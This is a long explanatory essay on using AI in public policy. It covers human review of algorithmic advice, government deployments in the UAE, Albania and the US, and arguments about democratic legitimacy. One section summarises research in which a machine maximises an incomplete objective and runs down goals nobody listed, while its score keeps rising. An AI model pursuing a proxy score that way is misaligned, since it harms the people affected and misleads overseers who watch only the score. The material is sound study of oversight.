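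An AI assistant can improve a discussion without giving a view on the policy. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to word messages. The person could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. This is the best evidence that software can improve a discussion without steering its result, although it comes from a single trial in which people controlled every message.

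A moderator that also decides who speaks and for how long has more power. In Anthis and colleagues' simulations, agents that spoke later or wrote more got budgets closer to their preferences, and human meetings may work similarly. The council could draw the speaking order by lot and set one word limit for everyone, so neither choice depends on the program.

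## Why should people judge the outcomes, and do they catch the errors?

A council that takes advice from a program usually still makes the final decision on the plan. One argument for this is that every objective function leaves out something residents care about, so someone has to check the results. Another is that a person must answer for the choice. Both arguments depend on people being able to recognise a bad result, and researchers have tested how well people do this when the advice comes from a machine.

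### What happens to a goal that nobody listed

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model to study incomplete objectives. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a machine a score that covers only some of them. All the features draw on one limited resource, such as land or money, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise its score.

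Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the objective. The same arithmetic applies to the town. Suppose residents care equally about fast journeys, low cost, clean air and quiet streets, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Squaring means each extra point on a goal uses up more of the 100 than the point before. The council tells the program only about speed and cost.

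| Stage | Speed | Low cost | Clean air | Quiet | Program's score | Residents' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the program helps residents, because the town starts with slow, expensive transport and plenty of clean air. Later, residents become worse off while the program's score keeps rising, so an official who watched only the score would see steady progress. The last step adds only 0.14 points to the score and takes almost 2 points from the residents.

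The unlisted goals run down to their minimum because, as long as some clean air remains, the program can raise its score by giving up a little of it for a little more speed. In the table, no goal can fall below zero. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an unlisted goal can fall far enough, the person's well-being eventually drops below any given level, whichever goals they put on the incomplete list.

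The proof assumes that the objective stays fixed and that the machine pursues it as far as possible. It also assumes that giving up some of one goal always frees resources for another, and that these trades get worse the further the machine takes them. These assumptions won't always hold in a real town. Fewer lorries, for example, can bring both cleaner air and quieter streets. A program that picks one of three road plans also can't push any goal very far, because engineers have already fixed what the plans contain. The argument is stronger against a program that searches billions of packages, or one that resets the traffic lights every minute for years.

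### Changing the objective along the way

In the paper's next setup, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either replaces the objective or switches the machine off. These reviews are not enough by themselves, because the machine could destroy a great deal of clean air for a tiny gain in speed before the first one. Switching it off immediately is therefore the only choice that guarantees no loss.

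Reviews become useful if the machine wastes nothing, giving up clean air only where that improves speed or cost. The person should then list the goals that yield the most benefit per unit of the resource. At the start of the town example, an extra unit does about seven times as much good for speed or cost as for air or quiet, so the council's list is the right one. At the early stage, all four goals yield the same benefit. By the later stage, clean air and quiet yield more, so the council should list them instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that each period between reviews leaves the person better off, provided the reviews are frequent relative to the machine's pace and the listed goals still yield more than the others.

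The machine can do even better if it can also hold the unlisted goals constant. The council could first list speed and clean air, which would move from 1 and 7 to 5 each while cost and quiet stayed the same. It could then list cost and quiet, and the town would reach a total of 20, the highest possible. But the machine would have to protect goals that nobody had described to it, which the paper calls a difficult problem.

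Another possibility is to limit how hard the machine optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work with other research on this idea. A program that stopped at the early stage would only have helped residents, though somebody would have to know when it had reached that stage.

The person in the model sees the whole state of the world and never misjudges it. The paper leaves limits on human reasoning and disagreements between people to later research. If Lindblom was right that people learn their weights from outcomes, real reviewers also have to work out what they want as they review. The mathematics therefore gives a reason to review outcomes, but experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers notice a missing goal.

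### Who answers for the choice?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in his 1976 book that computers should never make important decisions because they would always lack compassion and wisdom, though he accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which is calculation that a programmer can eventually write down, from choosing, which takes judgement that can include emotions and other things that aren't mathematical.

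In the town, calculating that plan A scores 70 points under the council's weights is deciding, while judging that faster journeys justify more asthma is choosing, even if the council does it by voting for a number.

*Judging Computation* traces some of Weizenbaum's thinking to his reading of Hannah Arendt on calculation and Hans Jonas on responsibility. It also quotes an interview in which he said the conduct of German academics under Hitler weighed on him. He was born in Germany and felt he couldn't do nothing while MIT behaved the same way. So he worried about what educated people allow to happen as well as what computers can do. He also feared programs so large that nobody understood them, because officials could blame the computer for results no one had chosen.

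Weizenbaum's claim about compassion depends on what computers might become, and many researchers would dispute the word "always", but his point about responsibility doesn't depend on future computers. Even if a program picked the best road every time, a resident whose street became louder could reasonably ask why, and somebody should be able to explain the choice and reverse it. A councillor who signs a recommendation she doesn't understand can take the blame but can't explain the choice, so a human signature alone doesn't meet Weizenbaum's standard.

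### People are inconsistent too

Human judgement also has a poor record. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites evidence that algorithms make some predictions for public policy more accurately, fairly and consistently than officials do. He also reports that US judges often make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Discretion lets officials respond to a family's particular circumstances, but also lets them treat similar families differently.

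This is a good reason to let programs forecast, and to use fixed rules where the same case comes up repeatedly. It does less to justify letting a program set the goals, since a formula that omits quiet streets will omit them every time. The reply is most a problem where people check forecasts, because an agency buys a program that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green points out that judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

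### How a risk score changed the weights

A forecast can also influence its reader's values. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) tested this online with 2,140 Americans. About half decided whether to release criminal defendants before trial, which means weighing the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest against the defendant's liberty. The rest decided on government loans for home improvements, which means weighing the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes. In each group, half saw a computer's estimate of the risk.

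Seeing the estimate might change people's decisions by changing how risky they think a case is. Green and Chen wanted to know whether it also changes how much weight people give to the same risk. Asking the people making decisions to estimate the risk would have drawn their attention to it, so a quarter of the participants estimated risks while the others made decisions about the same defendants and applicants.

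Suppose people without the computer's help put an applicant's risk of default at 30 per cent and approve seven in ten such applicants. If people with its help also say 30 per cent but approve only six in ten, they are giving more weight to the same risk. Green and Chen found shifts of this kind in both settings. With loans, people became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent. With defendants, they reacted more strongly as the risk rose, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. Both figures come from simulations that compared the observed behaviour with what would have happened if the scores had only improved people's forecasts.

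The participants were lay people who spent about 19 minutes on the whole task, including 30 decisions or 40 predictions, so the figures may not carry over to judges or loan officers. The experiment is from 2020, and its programs gave only a percentage, with no argument. Still, it identified a risk for the town that an accuracy test would not detect. If the council's screen shows a precise forecast of pollution but little about journeys, councillors may give clean air more weight than they voted to give it.

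### Forty-one rules that rely on a reviewer

Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

An agency can avoid a ban on purely automated decisions by having somebody approve each one. Even officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were, and judges in several American jurisdictions overrode advice to release defendants and detained too many people. Explanations and training are usual conditions for meaningful review, but in some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and training reduced the tendency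 to defer to machines without removing it.

One study found that staff who screened calls about children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their program's errors. Green mentions this study but gives more weight to the larger number of studies in which people overrode programs poorly.

Green also objects that a reviewer can shield the people who bought a bad system from blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had himself said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system. In a similar evasion, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use risk scores in sentencing and upheld one sentence on the ground that the score had made no difference. Green replies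 that a score can improve decisions only if it changes some of them.

He would require an agency to justify a program in writing, show evidence that its form of human review works, and win public approval before using it. People would still do assessments, but much of that work would happen earlier and be done by people with the power to reject the whole system.

### Caseworkers who kept their own decisions

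More recent evidence from a child welfare office points to the opposite problem, in which staff ignore the machine. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of meetings where teams in Douglas County, Colorado, decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams saw a score from 1 to 20, which used 460 pieces of data to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. At the time, a child with a score of 20 had a 35 per cent chance of removal.

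Eiermann and colleagues had usable recordings of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports, only some of which went to teams with access to the score. Those teams were supposed to discuss a report and reach a view before looking at the score. When the score matched their view, they welcomed it and moved on. They dismissed middling scores as useless. When the score conflicted with their view, they usually explained why it must be wrong. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed what a team did, both times towards looking into the case further.

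Some of the teams' reasons were sound. The program used past records and nothing from the new report, so a score could be low for a child who had just been injured. Others were based on mistakes, such as the belief that the score included parents' criminal records. The study didn't establish which decisions were right, so it can't show how often staff rejected good advice. It also covers one county soon after it adopted the tool, and the staff knew researchers were recording them.

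Judges may make better decisions than a risk score would, even when seeing the score doesn't help them. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw risk scores in a randomly chosen share of cases. In an analysis published in 2025, they found that the scores did not clearly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, but that following the scores alone would have led to worse decisions.

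Newer AI can still influence experts. In the Anthropic study, most analysts adopted their AI agent's choice of outcome measure. That agent could give reasons for its choice, while the Colorado program displayed a number and a chart. People may defer to one system and ignore another, and a council can't tell which will happen just by checking that a person approves the result.

### The studies behind the recent warnings

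Commentators have also raised these doubts as governments adopt more AI. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* warns that a reviewer may lack the information, time, expertise or support to challenge a system. Its warning matches much of Green's review, but the article reports no data of its own.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people in his experiments relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. This would matter greatly for a council that used a planner every month, but the article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes.

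Spatola also cites a Stanford analysis of when explanations help, which draws on a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues. In the study, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind agreement when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. People were also more careful when the reward for a correct answer was bigger. The study helps explain why explanations failed in the older experiments. A councillor can check pollution predictions using a map that compares them with readings from roadside instruments, whereas a page of reasons may sound convincing without helping the councillor check them.

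Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that review often comes too late because designers have already fixed the weights. He imagines a city whose software gradually moves investment towards successful neighbourhoods and police towards areas with more recorded incidents. The extra police record more incidents, which seem to justify sending even more police. Each output looks reasonable, so an official who approves them one by one never sees the pattern. Although the city is invented, the example gives a reason to review totals as well as individual cases.

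### When a reviewer overrules the council's values

Reviewers can also undo trade-offs that policymakers chose deliberately. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes an employment service in which policymakers choose a program for its effect on weighted social aims and caseworkers make the final decisions. If caseworkers are free to ignore the program, the policymakers no longer control the result.

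A limit on overrides may not prevent this. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 training places, and the program gives 20 places to parents with heavy care duties because the council wants to help them. Caseworkers are allowed to change 10 per cent of the recommendations, or 20 in all. They could take places from ten of the parents and give them to ten people who seem more likely to find work. The parents would lose half their places, even though caseworkers had followed 90 per cent of the recommendations. Tschiatschek and colleagues also found that a limited number of overrides could have large effects, but they simulated the overrides on a standard dataset and did not test real caseworkers.

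The caseworkers might be right, since they meet the applicants. But they should know which aims the council weighted, and the council should see the combined effect of their changes. It could then decide whether the caseworkers were correcting the program or replacing the council's policy with their own.

### What makes review more than a signature

These studies suggest conditions under which a reviewer could do useful work, though researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

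| Condition | What the town would do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Several options | Show all the efficient plans and their effects before any ranking | Little direct evidence; Green calls tools that support a decision without recommending one promising but in need of testing |
| A view before the advice | Have councillors record a first choice | Helped in experiments that Green cites; in Colorado, staff rarely changed their first view |
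| Effects by group | Report the noise and pollution each district would get | Researchers used such figures to find harm, but did not test whether they help reviewers |
| Enough time | Allow weeks for questions and independent checks | Neither Green and Chen nor Eiermann and colleagues varied it |
| Authority to refuse | Let the council reject every plan without penalty | Common in practice, but often led to worse decisions by itself |
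| Checks after adoption | Measure the results and set a date to reconsider | Recommended by Spatola and Santoro; neither reports a trial |

Most of this evidence concerns officials who handle one person's case at a time. Green distinguishes this oversight from public scrutiny of a whole system. A council that studies three road plans for months has more time than the teams in Colorado, which spent about 12 minutes on each report. People in Oregon and Boston rejected whole plans once they saw the results. These cases give some reason to expect that people will notice an outcome they can't accept, at least when it affects them.

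They give much less reason to expect people to notice a false forecast. If the program underestimates pollution under plan A by a third, councillors may compare the three plans carefully and still approve plan A, when they would have rejected it had they known the true level. The town therefore needs both engineers who didn't build the program to check its forecasts and councillors to judge whether the effects are worth having.

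The council could test its review before relying on it by putting known errors, such as a school missing from the noise map, into some practice forecasts. It could then count how many errors the reviewers find and how many sound forecasts they reject. Repeating the test after a year would show whether the reviewers had grown less careful, as Spatola's experiments suggest they might. After the road opens, instruments can measure air quality and residents can report effects that nobody thought to measure. If the results are much worse than the forecast, somebody needs the power and the money to change the road, because by then it is too late to refuse the plan.

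## Would a policy weighed by a machine be legitimate?

Even if a planner forecast perfectly and passed every review, it would still be an open question whether its choice should bind anyone. Legitimacy is the right of a public body to make binding decisions. Perceived legitimacy is whether people believe it has that right. A government can have either without the other, since people may trust one that has no right to rule them. The distinction now matters in practice because several governments have given AI a formal role in their decisions.

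### What governments have handed over

The United Arab Emirates has announced some of the largest plans. In June 2025 its prime minister said that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*). In September 2026 the cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised assistants that analyse proposed policies and laws and estimate their effects. The system will also take national priorities into account and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*, 2026), so its role includes weighing as well as forecasting.

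A separate plan from April 2026 involves agentic AI, or programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. The plan aims to move half of government sectors and services to such programs within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Much of the work involves routine services. A personal assistant called Mira, due to start in March 2027, will first help people with matters such as work permits and passports, as The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) explains. But the project also has a strategic track that covers policy and long-range planning, and more than 100 federal officials attended its opening workshop, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

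The president ordered the April plan, and he and the cabinet set the priorities. Ministers still answer for policy, and one Emirati specialist quoted in *Emirati experts* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, stressed that the adviser would not replace their judgement or accountability. But ministers may feel pressure to agree with it, because the government will assess them on how quickly and how well they adopt AI. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) reports that the cabinet also approved a system for issuing decisions with AI support so that work can continue without interruption. The rulers of the seven emirates choose the president from among themselves, so residents can't vote out the people who set the machine's priorities.

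Albania's case is more limited in scope. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant that already helped people use government websites, as a "minister" for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts and keep them free of corruption. A presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella, so someone who can lose an election is still accountable for it. Its aims come from procurement law and the government. A program that takes no bribes can still favour a bidder if somebody writes the criteria to suit that bidder, so the integrity of its makers matters too. In December 2025 a court placed the director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of tenders.

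US agencies have used AI, or planned to use it, to review and draft regulations. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by the president, had built an AI program to find federal regulations to abolish. An estimate in an internal presentation was that about 100,000 of some 200,000 rules could be abolished because no law required them. A White House spokesman said nobody had approved a single plan. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer had told staff the rules only needed to be "good enough".

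Choosing which rules to abolish by testing whether a law requires them involves a value judgement, even though the test looks like a legal question. Congress often allows an agency to protect people without ordering it to do so. A program that marks every optional rule for removal gives no weight to the accidents or illnesses that those rules prevent. The president and his appointees chose that test. Agency heads must sign the resulting changes, usually after inviting public comment, and courts can strike them down.

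| Government | What the AI does | Who sets the aims | Who signs or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Recommends policies to ministers; carries out services | The president and the cabinet | Ministers, who answer to the rulers |
| Albania | Helps with procurement, with a planned role in awarding contracts | Parliament through procurement law, and the government | The prime minister |
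| United States | Picks out rules to abolish; drafts new ones | Congress through statutes, and the president and his appointees | Agency heads, subject to the courts |

In all three countries, people still set the broad aims and a person answers for the result. The arguments for and against machine government are largely about whether that is enough to make a policy legitimate.

### Sætra's defence of rule by machine

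Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, asks whether a society should let AI make policy if it did so better than people. A technocracy is rule by technical experts, and in his version the experts are machines. He calls the defence shallow because he sets aside problems such as bias and surveillance and assumes the machine really is better. He doesn't think current AI could run such a system, and says readers may treat the paper as void if AI never reaches that level.

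To keep engineering out of the argument, he imagines a magical decision box. A society discovers a box of unknown origin that accepts goals and limits and returns policies. In rigorous tests it reaches the goals much better than human experts do, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it arrives at its answers either. Sætra's case for using it has three premises:

1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find those values.
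2. Governments should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
3. In certain areas, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies.

Sætra then considers five objections. One, from Aristotle, is that people need to take part in politics to live well. Sætra answers that Aristotle also praised the life of the philosopher who withdraws from politics, and that most people play little part in politics now.

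Another objection is that people won't regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra replies that they would still take part, by debating the values that the machine must serve. He thinks this debate might be easier to join than today's arguments over technical policy. Everyone would be equally free to take part, though equally shut out of the detailed decisions. He also points to theories that don't base legitimacy on participation, such as that of Thomas Hobbes, who based it on a contract that gives people security.

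He replies to the objection that computers should not make decisions affecting people's lives by arguing that this would rule out even the systems that help drivers brake. On transparency, he argues that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and that people could judge the machine by its results. On accountability, he suggests that the law could hold the makers responsible, or that a council of people could supervise the machine.

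Sætra concludes that the objections fail only if people can intervene, scale the system back and run things without it. They must also keep control, through a democratic process, of society's fundamental values and direction. He adds that a machine built by people, unlike the box, gives some power to its makers, many of whom want to make a profit.

### Where the defence is weak

The braking example does not fully support Sætra's argument. Nearly everyone in a car wants it to stop before it hits something, so the computer serves an agreed goal. People who accept help with braking can still object to a machine deciding how much asthma to allow in exchange for a faster road.

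His proposal to judge the machine by results works only if the results arrive in time and people can tell what caused them. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes a British reform of 2014 that paid 21 private companies to supervise offenders after prison, with part of the payment depending on how many reoffended. The data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the outcome to a particular company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who reoffended committed 22 per cent more offences each. Ending the contracts early cost £467 million. A council that judged its planner by results could likewise take years to notice a mistake.

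Gilbert also gives some support to Sætra's claim, which is only that machine government could be better than what people have now. She recalls watching four men from the same school produce policies overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer. A machine that checked the evidence would improve on that, but so would requiring the men to consult somebody who knew the subject.

The weakest part of the defence is the line between a society's values and its policies. Suppose the townspeople debate their values and tell the box that they want short journeys and clean air. The box still can't choose between plan A, the wide road, and plan C, the centre with few cars. Either the people also set the weights, so that they have done the weighing and the box works out what follows, or the box sets the weights and the people lose control of the town's direction. Sætra's condition seems to require that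 the people set the weights, which is much less radical than a technocracy.

The line is even harder to draw if Lindblom was right that people learn their values by choosing between policies, because a society that stopped making those choices would gradually lose its best way to learn which values to give the machine. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political and leaves open whether AI can handle the "wicked" problems that Rittel and Webber described.

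### Participation, public reasons and equal standing

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, calls government by computer programs "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) he argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in decisions and understand them. Governments increasingly rely on programs that limit both, which in his view threatens legitimacy even when the programs are accurate. He doubts that remedies such as human review, or tools that let citizens watch the authorities, would be enough.

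Danaher and Sætra disagree about how a machine would compare with today's governments. According to Sætra, Danaher argues that a machine that is hard to understand can't be excused by pointing out that existing bureaucracies are too, because a fault in the present system is no reason to accept a more serious one. Sætra answers that a machine would be an improvement if it made government more efficient and left the rest of political life unchanged. This answer depends largely on the second condition, and Danaher's complaint is that political life would not stay the same.

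In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (2022), Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari use a theory on which a decision by an official who applies the law is legitimate only if it serves the democratic lawmaker's aims and rests on reasons that fit those aims and are accessible to the public. Programs that learn from data pick out statistical patterns, which may be neither reasons of the right kind nor accessible to the public.

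Suppose a law requires a town to give flats to the families in greatest need. An official who explains that one family has a damp bedroom and a sick child has given a reason that fits the law. A program might rank the same family first because the family's records resemble those of earlier tenants. Even if both choose the right family every time, only the official has explained the decision in terms the lawmaker would recognise. Beckman and colleagues don't reject every use of such programs, but they ask how much a program replaces decisions people used to make for public reasons, and whether the institutions around it still supply such reasons.

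On this theory, the town's weighted sum does better than many human decisions. If elected councillors voted for weights of 0.7 and 0.3, anyone can see why plan A won and whose aims it served. The method of calculation is therefore not the problem, but even a simple formula would fail the test if an unelected consultant set its weights, because it wouldn't serve aims the lawmaker had chosen.

Johannes Himmelreich's *Should We Automate Democracy?* (2022) argues that proposals to let AI vote or make law on people's behalf rest on too narrow a view of democracy, as a device that collects preferences and produces decisions. If democracy also matters because citizens deal with one another as equals and govern together, they could get exactly the policies they want from a machine and still lose something valuable. This argument will not persuade someone who values democracy only for its results,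 and building better machines can't resolve that disagreement.

### Would a better machine answer the objections?

Explanations alone would not have prevented one of the worst failures of automated government. In a commentary on the Emirati plan, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued 433,000 people on benefits for A$1.7 billion between 2015 and 2019. Its central calculation was easy to explain. The program spread a person's yearly earnings evenly over the year, so somebody who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It could then treat benefits paid during the months without work as a debt. A public inquiry found the scheme neither fair nor legal.

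A capable and explainable program might have noticed the error, but the people who received the demands would still have needed someone with the authority to cancel them. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say that such systems force citizens to prove their innocence, which is hardest for those with little money or time. They call the Emirati plan reckless. Their cases are strong evidence against automating benefits without a proper appeal, but weaker evidence about an adviser to ministers, because the programs involved decided what individuals owed or received, not what national policy should be.

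The philosophical arguments depend on different premises, and better technology would affect them differently.

| Argument | Premise on which it turns | If machines become more capable and explainable |
|---|---|---|
| Sætra's defence | People can set a society's values without also choosing its policies | The premise remains in doubt, because a better machine still needs weights |
| Danaher on understanding | People can't follow how the program decides | The objection weakens, provided that ordinary people can follow the explanation |
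| Danaher on participation | A legitimate procedure must let people take part | The objection remains |
| Beckman and colleagues | Officials must act on public reasons that fit the lawmaker's aims | A machine could meet the requirement if its stated reasons were its real ones and the lawmaker had set the aims |
| Himmelreich | Democracy is valuable for more than the decisions it produces | The objection remains |

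The objections about participation and equal standing apply mainly to machines that replace people's choices. They don't rule out a program that searches for efficient plans or calculates what the council's weights imply. A very capable machine might make the objections more pressing, because people would be more tempted to stop taking part.

### Laundering a value judgement

Lawyers who study government agencies share some of these worries. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, supports much wider use of AI in US government but opposes using it to decide what to value. He divides agency decisions into three types. In the first, officials apply fairly definite rules to many cases, as with disability benefits. In the second, they write technical rules based on scientific evidence. In the third, they make choices on which reasonable people disagree even when the science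 is settled, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions.

Caputo thinks AI could do a great deal in the first type, and in the second could help people produce and check long technical records. In the third, he warns of "values laundering", in which an agency can pass a political choice through a program so that it looks like a technical result. He notes that critics have made the same complaint about scientific advisers, so the practice is older than AI.

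Suppose a safety rule would cost £20 million today and save ten lives in 20 years. An agency values each life saved at £3 million, so the benefit totals £30 million. Because the benefit comes later, the agency also reduces it by a fixed percentage, called the discount rate, for every year of waiting.

| Discount rate | Value today of the lives saved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year | £22.3 million | Benefits exceed the cost |
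| 3.5% a year | £15.1 million | The cost exceeds the benefits |

The evidence is the same in both rows. A program that reported only that the rule "fails the cost-benefit test" would hide the deciding judgement, which is how much a life saved in the future counts today. Caputo wants AI to tell legislators which values a conclusion depends on and how it would change with others. More generally, the program should lay out the trade-offs and who would gain or lose, and democratic institutions should then choose.

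He would make this a legal requirement. An agency that relied on an AI system would have to publish a file on its purpose, data, tests and changes, and explain how it had set any weights or acceptable error rates. If an update changed outcomes substantially, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects, because a new version of a model can amount to a new rule. Otherwise, the town's supplier could change the balance between speed and clean air in a routine update that no councillor had seen.

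An agency could use the explanation itself to steer people. Caputo suggests that the law should require the agency to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for each, and that an independent body should check samples of what the program tells people. He also acknowledges that Congress often can't or won't settle such questions, and that AI can't make it do so. The agency would then still have to decide, but people could at least see what it had decided and who was responsible.

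The size of the problem is uncertain. US agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and class 445 of them as high-impact. Those figures cover every kind of use, so they don't show how often a program settles a political choice. Caputo's scheme is a proposal, and he accepts that it would fail if the resources needed to check AI grew as fast as the complexity of the systems.

His more speculative hopes are hard to reconcile with this warning. He suggests that if developers could reliably make AI pursue the objectives in a statute, people would need to supervise it less. That may be true of benefit claims. But a statute that requires clean air at reasonable cost doesn't specify how much cost is reasonable, so a machine that followed it faithfully would still have to choose a limit.

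### How much say people would give a machine

In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) used an online experiment with 572 people to study what ordinary people would accept. Participants considered decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. They then judged whether citizens could take part, whether the process was sound and whether the results would be good.

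Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone, and they tended to see decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate. The researchers found no difference between politicians alone and politicians working with AI in how participants rated the process or the results. This is only modest evidence that adding AI is harmless, because an experiment with about 190 people in each of three groups would often miss a gap smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, which many researchers would call small.

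In *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) report three studies of people in the UK. Participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight in decisions than politicians, experts or citizens, and preferred it to advise them. Haesevoets and others had earlier studied business decisions with about 1,000 managers. The managers became more willing to accept a split between humans and AI as the human share rose to about 70 per cent, after which a larger human share made little difference. They may not want the same balance in government as in their own companies.

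Survey results are less consistent because they depend so much on the question. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, but 69 per cent of people in the UK were opposed. The answers may have reflected annoyance with politicians as much as confidence in algorithms.

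In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, roughly seven in ten accepted some role for AI in looking for fraud in benefit claims, but most wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. People who accept AI in government services may therefore not accept it in policy decisions. Participants in the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues were likewise more satisfied when they took part themselves than when they sent an agent.

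All these answers concern imagined or low-stakes decisions. None came from people who had lived for years under policies weighed by a machine, and that experience might make people more or less favorable to such policies.

### Acceptance and the right to decide

Even overwhelming acceptance would not give a machine or its owners the right to decide, partly because people may accept a decision for reasons unrelated to that right. Ruotong Wang and colleagues (2020) found that people judged an algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this affected their judgment more than learning that the algorithm was heavily biased against certain groups. In the town, 9,000 drivers might praise a planner that chose the wide road, but their approval would be poor evidence that it had treated the 300 families beside the road properly.

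People may also accept a program because they think its answers are neutral. They might withdraw their support if they learned that a supplier had chosen the weights, because they had never supported that arrangement. The experiments on politicians who work with AI have a similar limitation. Participants who approve of shared decisions probably imagine politicians who study the advice, but the evidence on human review suggests that real officials may do much less.

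Public acceptance doesn't give a government the right to rule, because a government could win acceptance through advertising. Low acceptance doesn't disprove that right either. Residents may hate a parking charge that their elected council had every right to introduce. Acceptance still matters in practice, since a policy that people refuse to obey won't work, and widespread distrust is a good reason for officials to look for a fault in the procedure.

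Unlike a survey, a vote can authorise someone to act. Suppose the town holds a referendum, and 60 per cent of voters agree to let a planner choose road schemes for four years, using published weights that the council can change. The planner's choices would have a democratic basis, much like those of an official appointed under the law. The losing 40 per cent would keep their rights, and could campaign against renewing the arrangement when it expired.

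A vote to hand over the choice permanently would be much harder to justify. Residents who moved to the town or came of age ten years later would live under a program they had never approved and could not remove. Sætra's condition that people be able to scale the system back addresses this, but a legal power to switch the program off isn't enough. If the town has dismissed its traffic engineers and lost the records they used, a council that wants to end the arrangement may have nobody left who can plan a road without the program.
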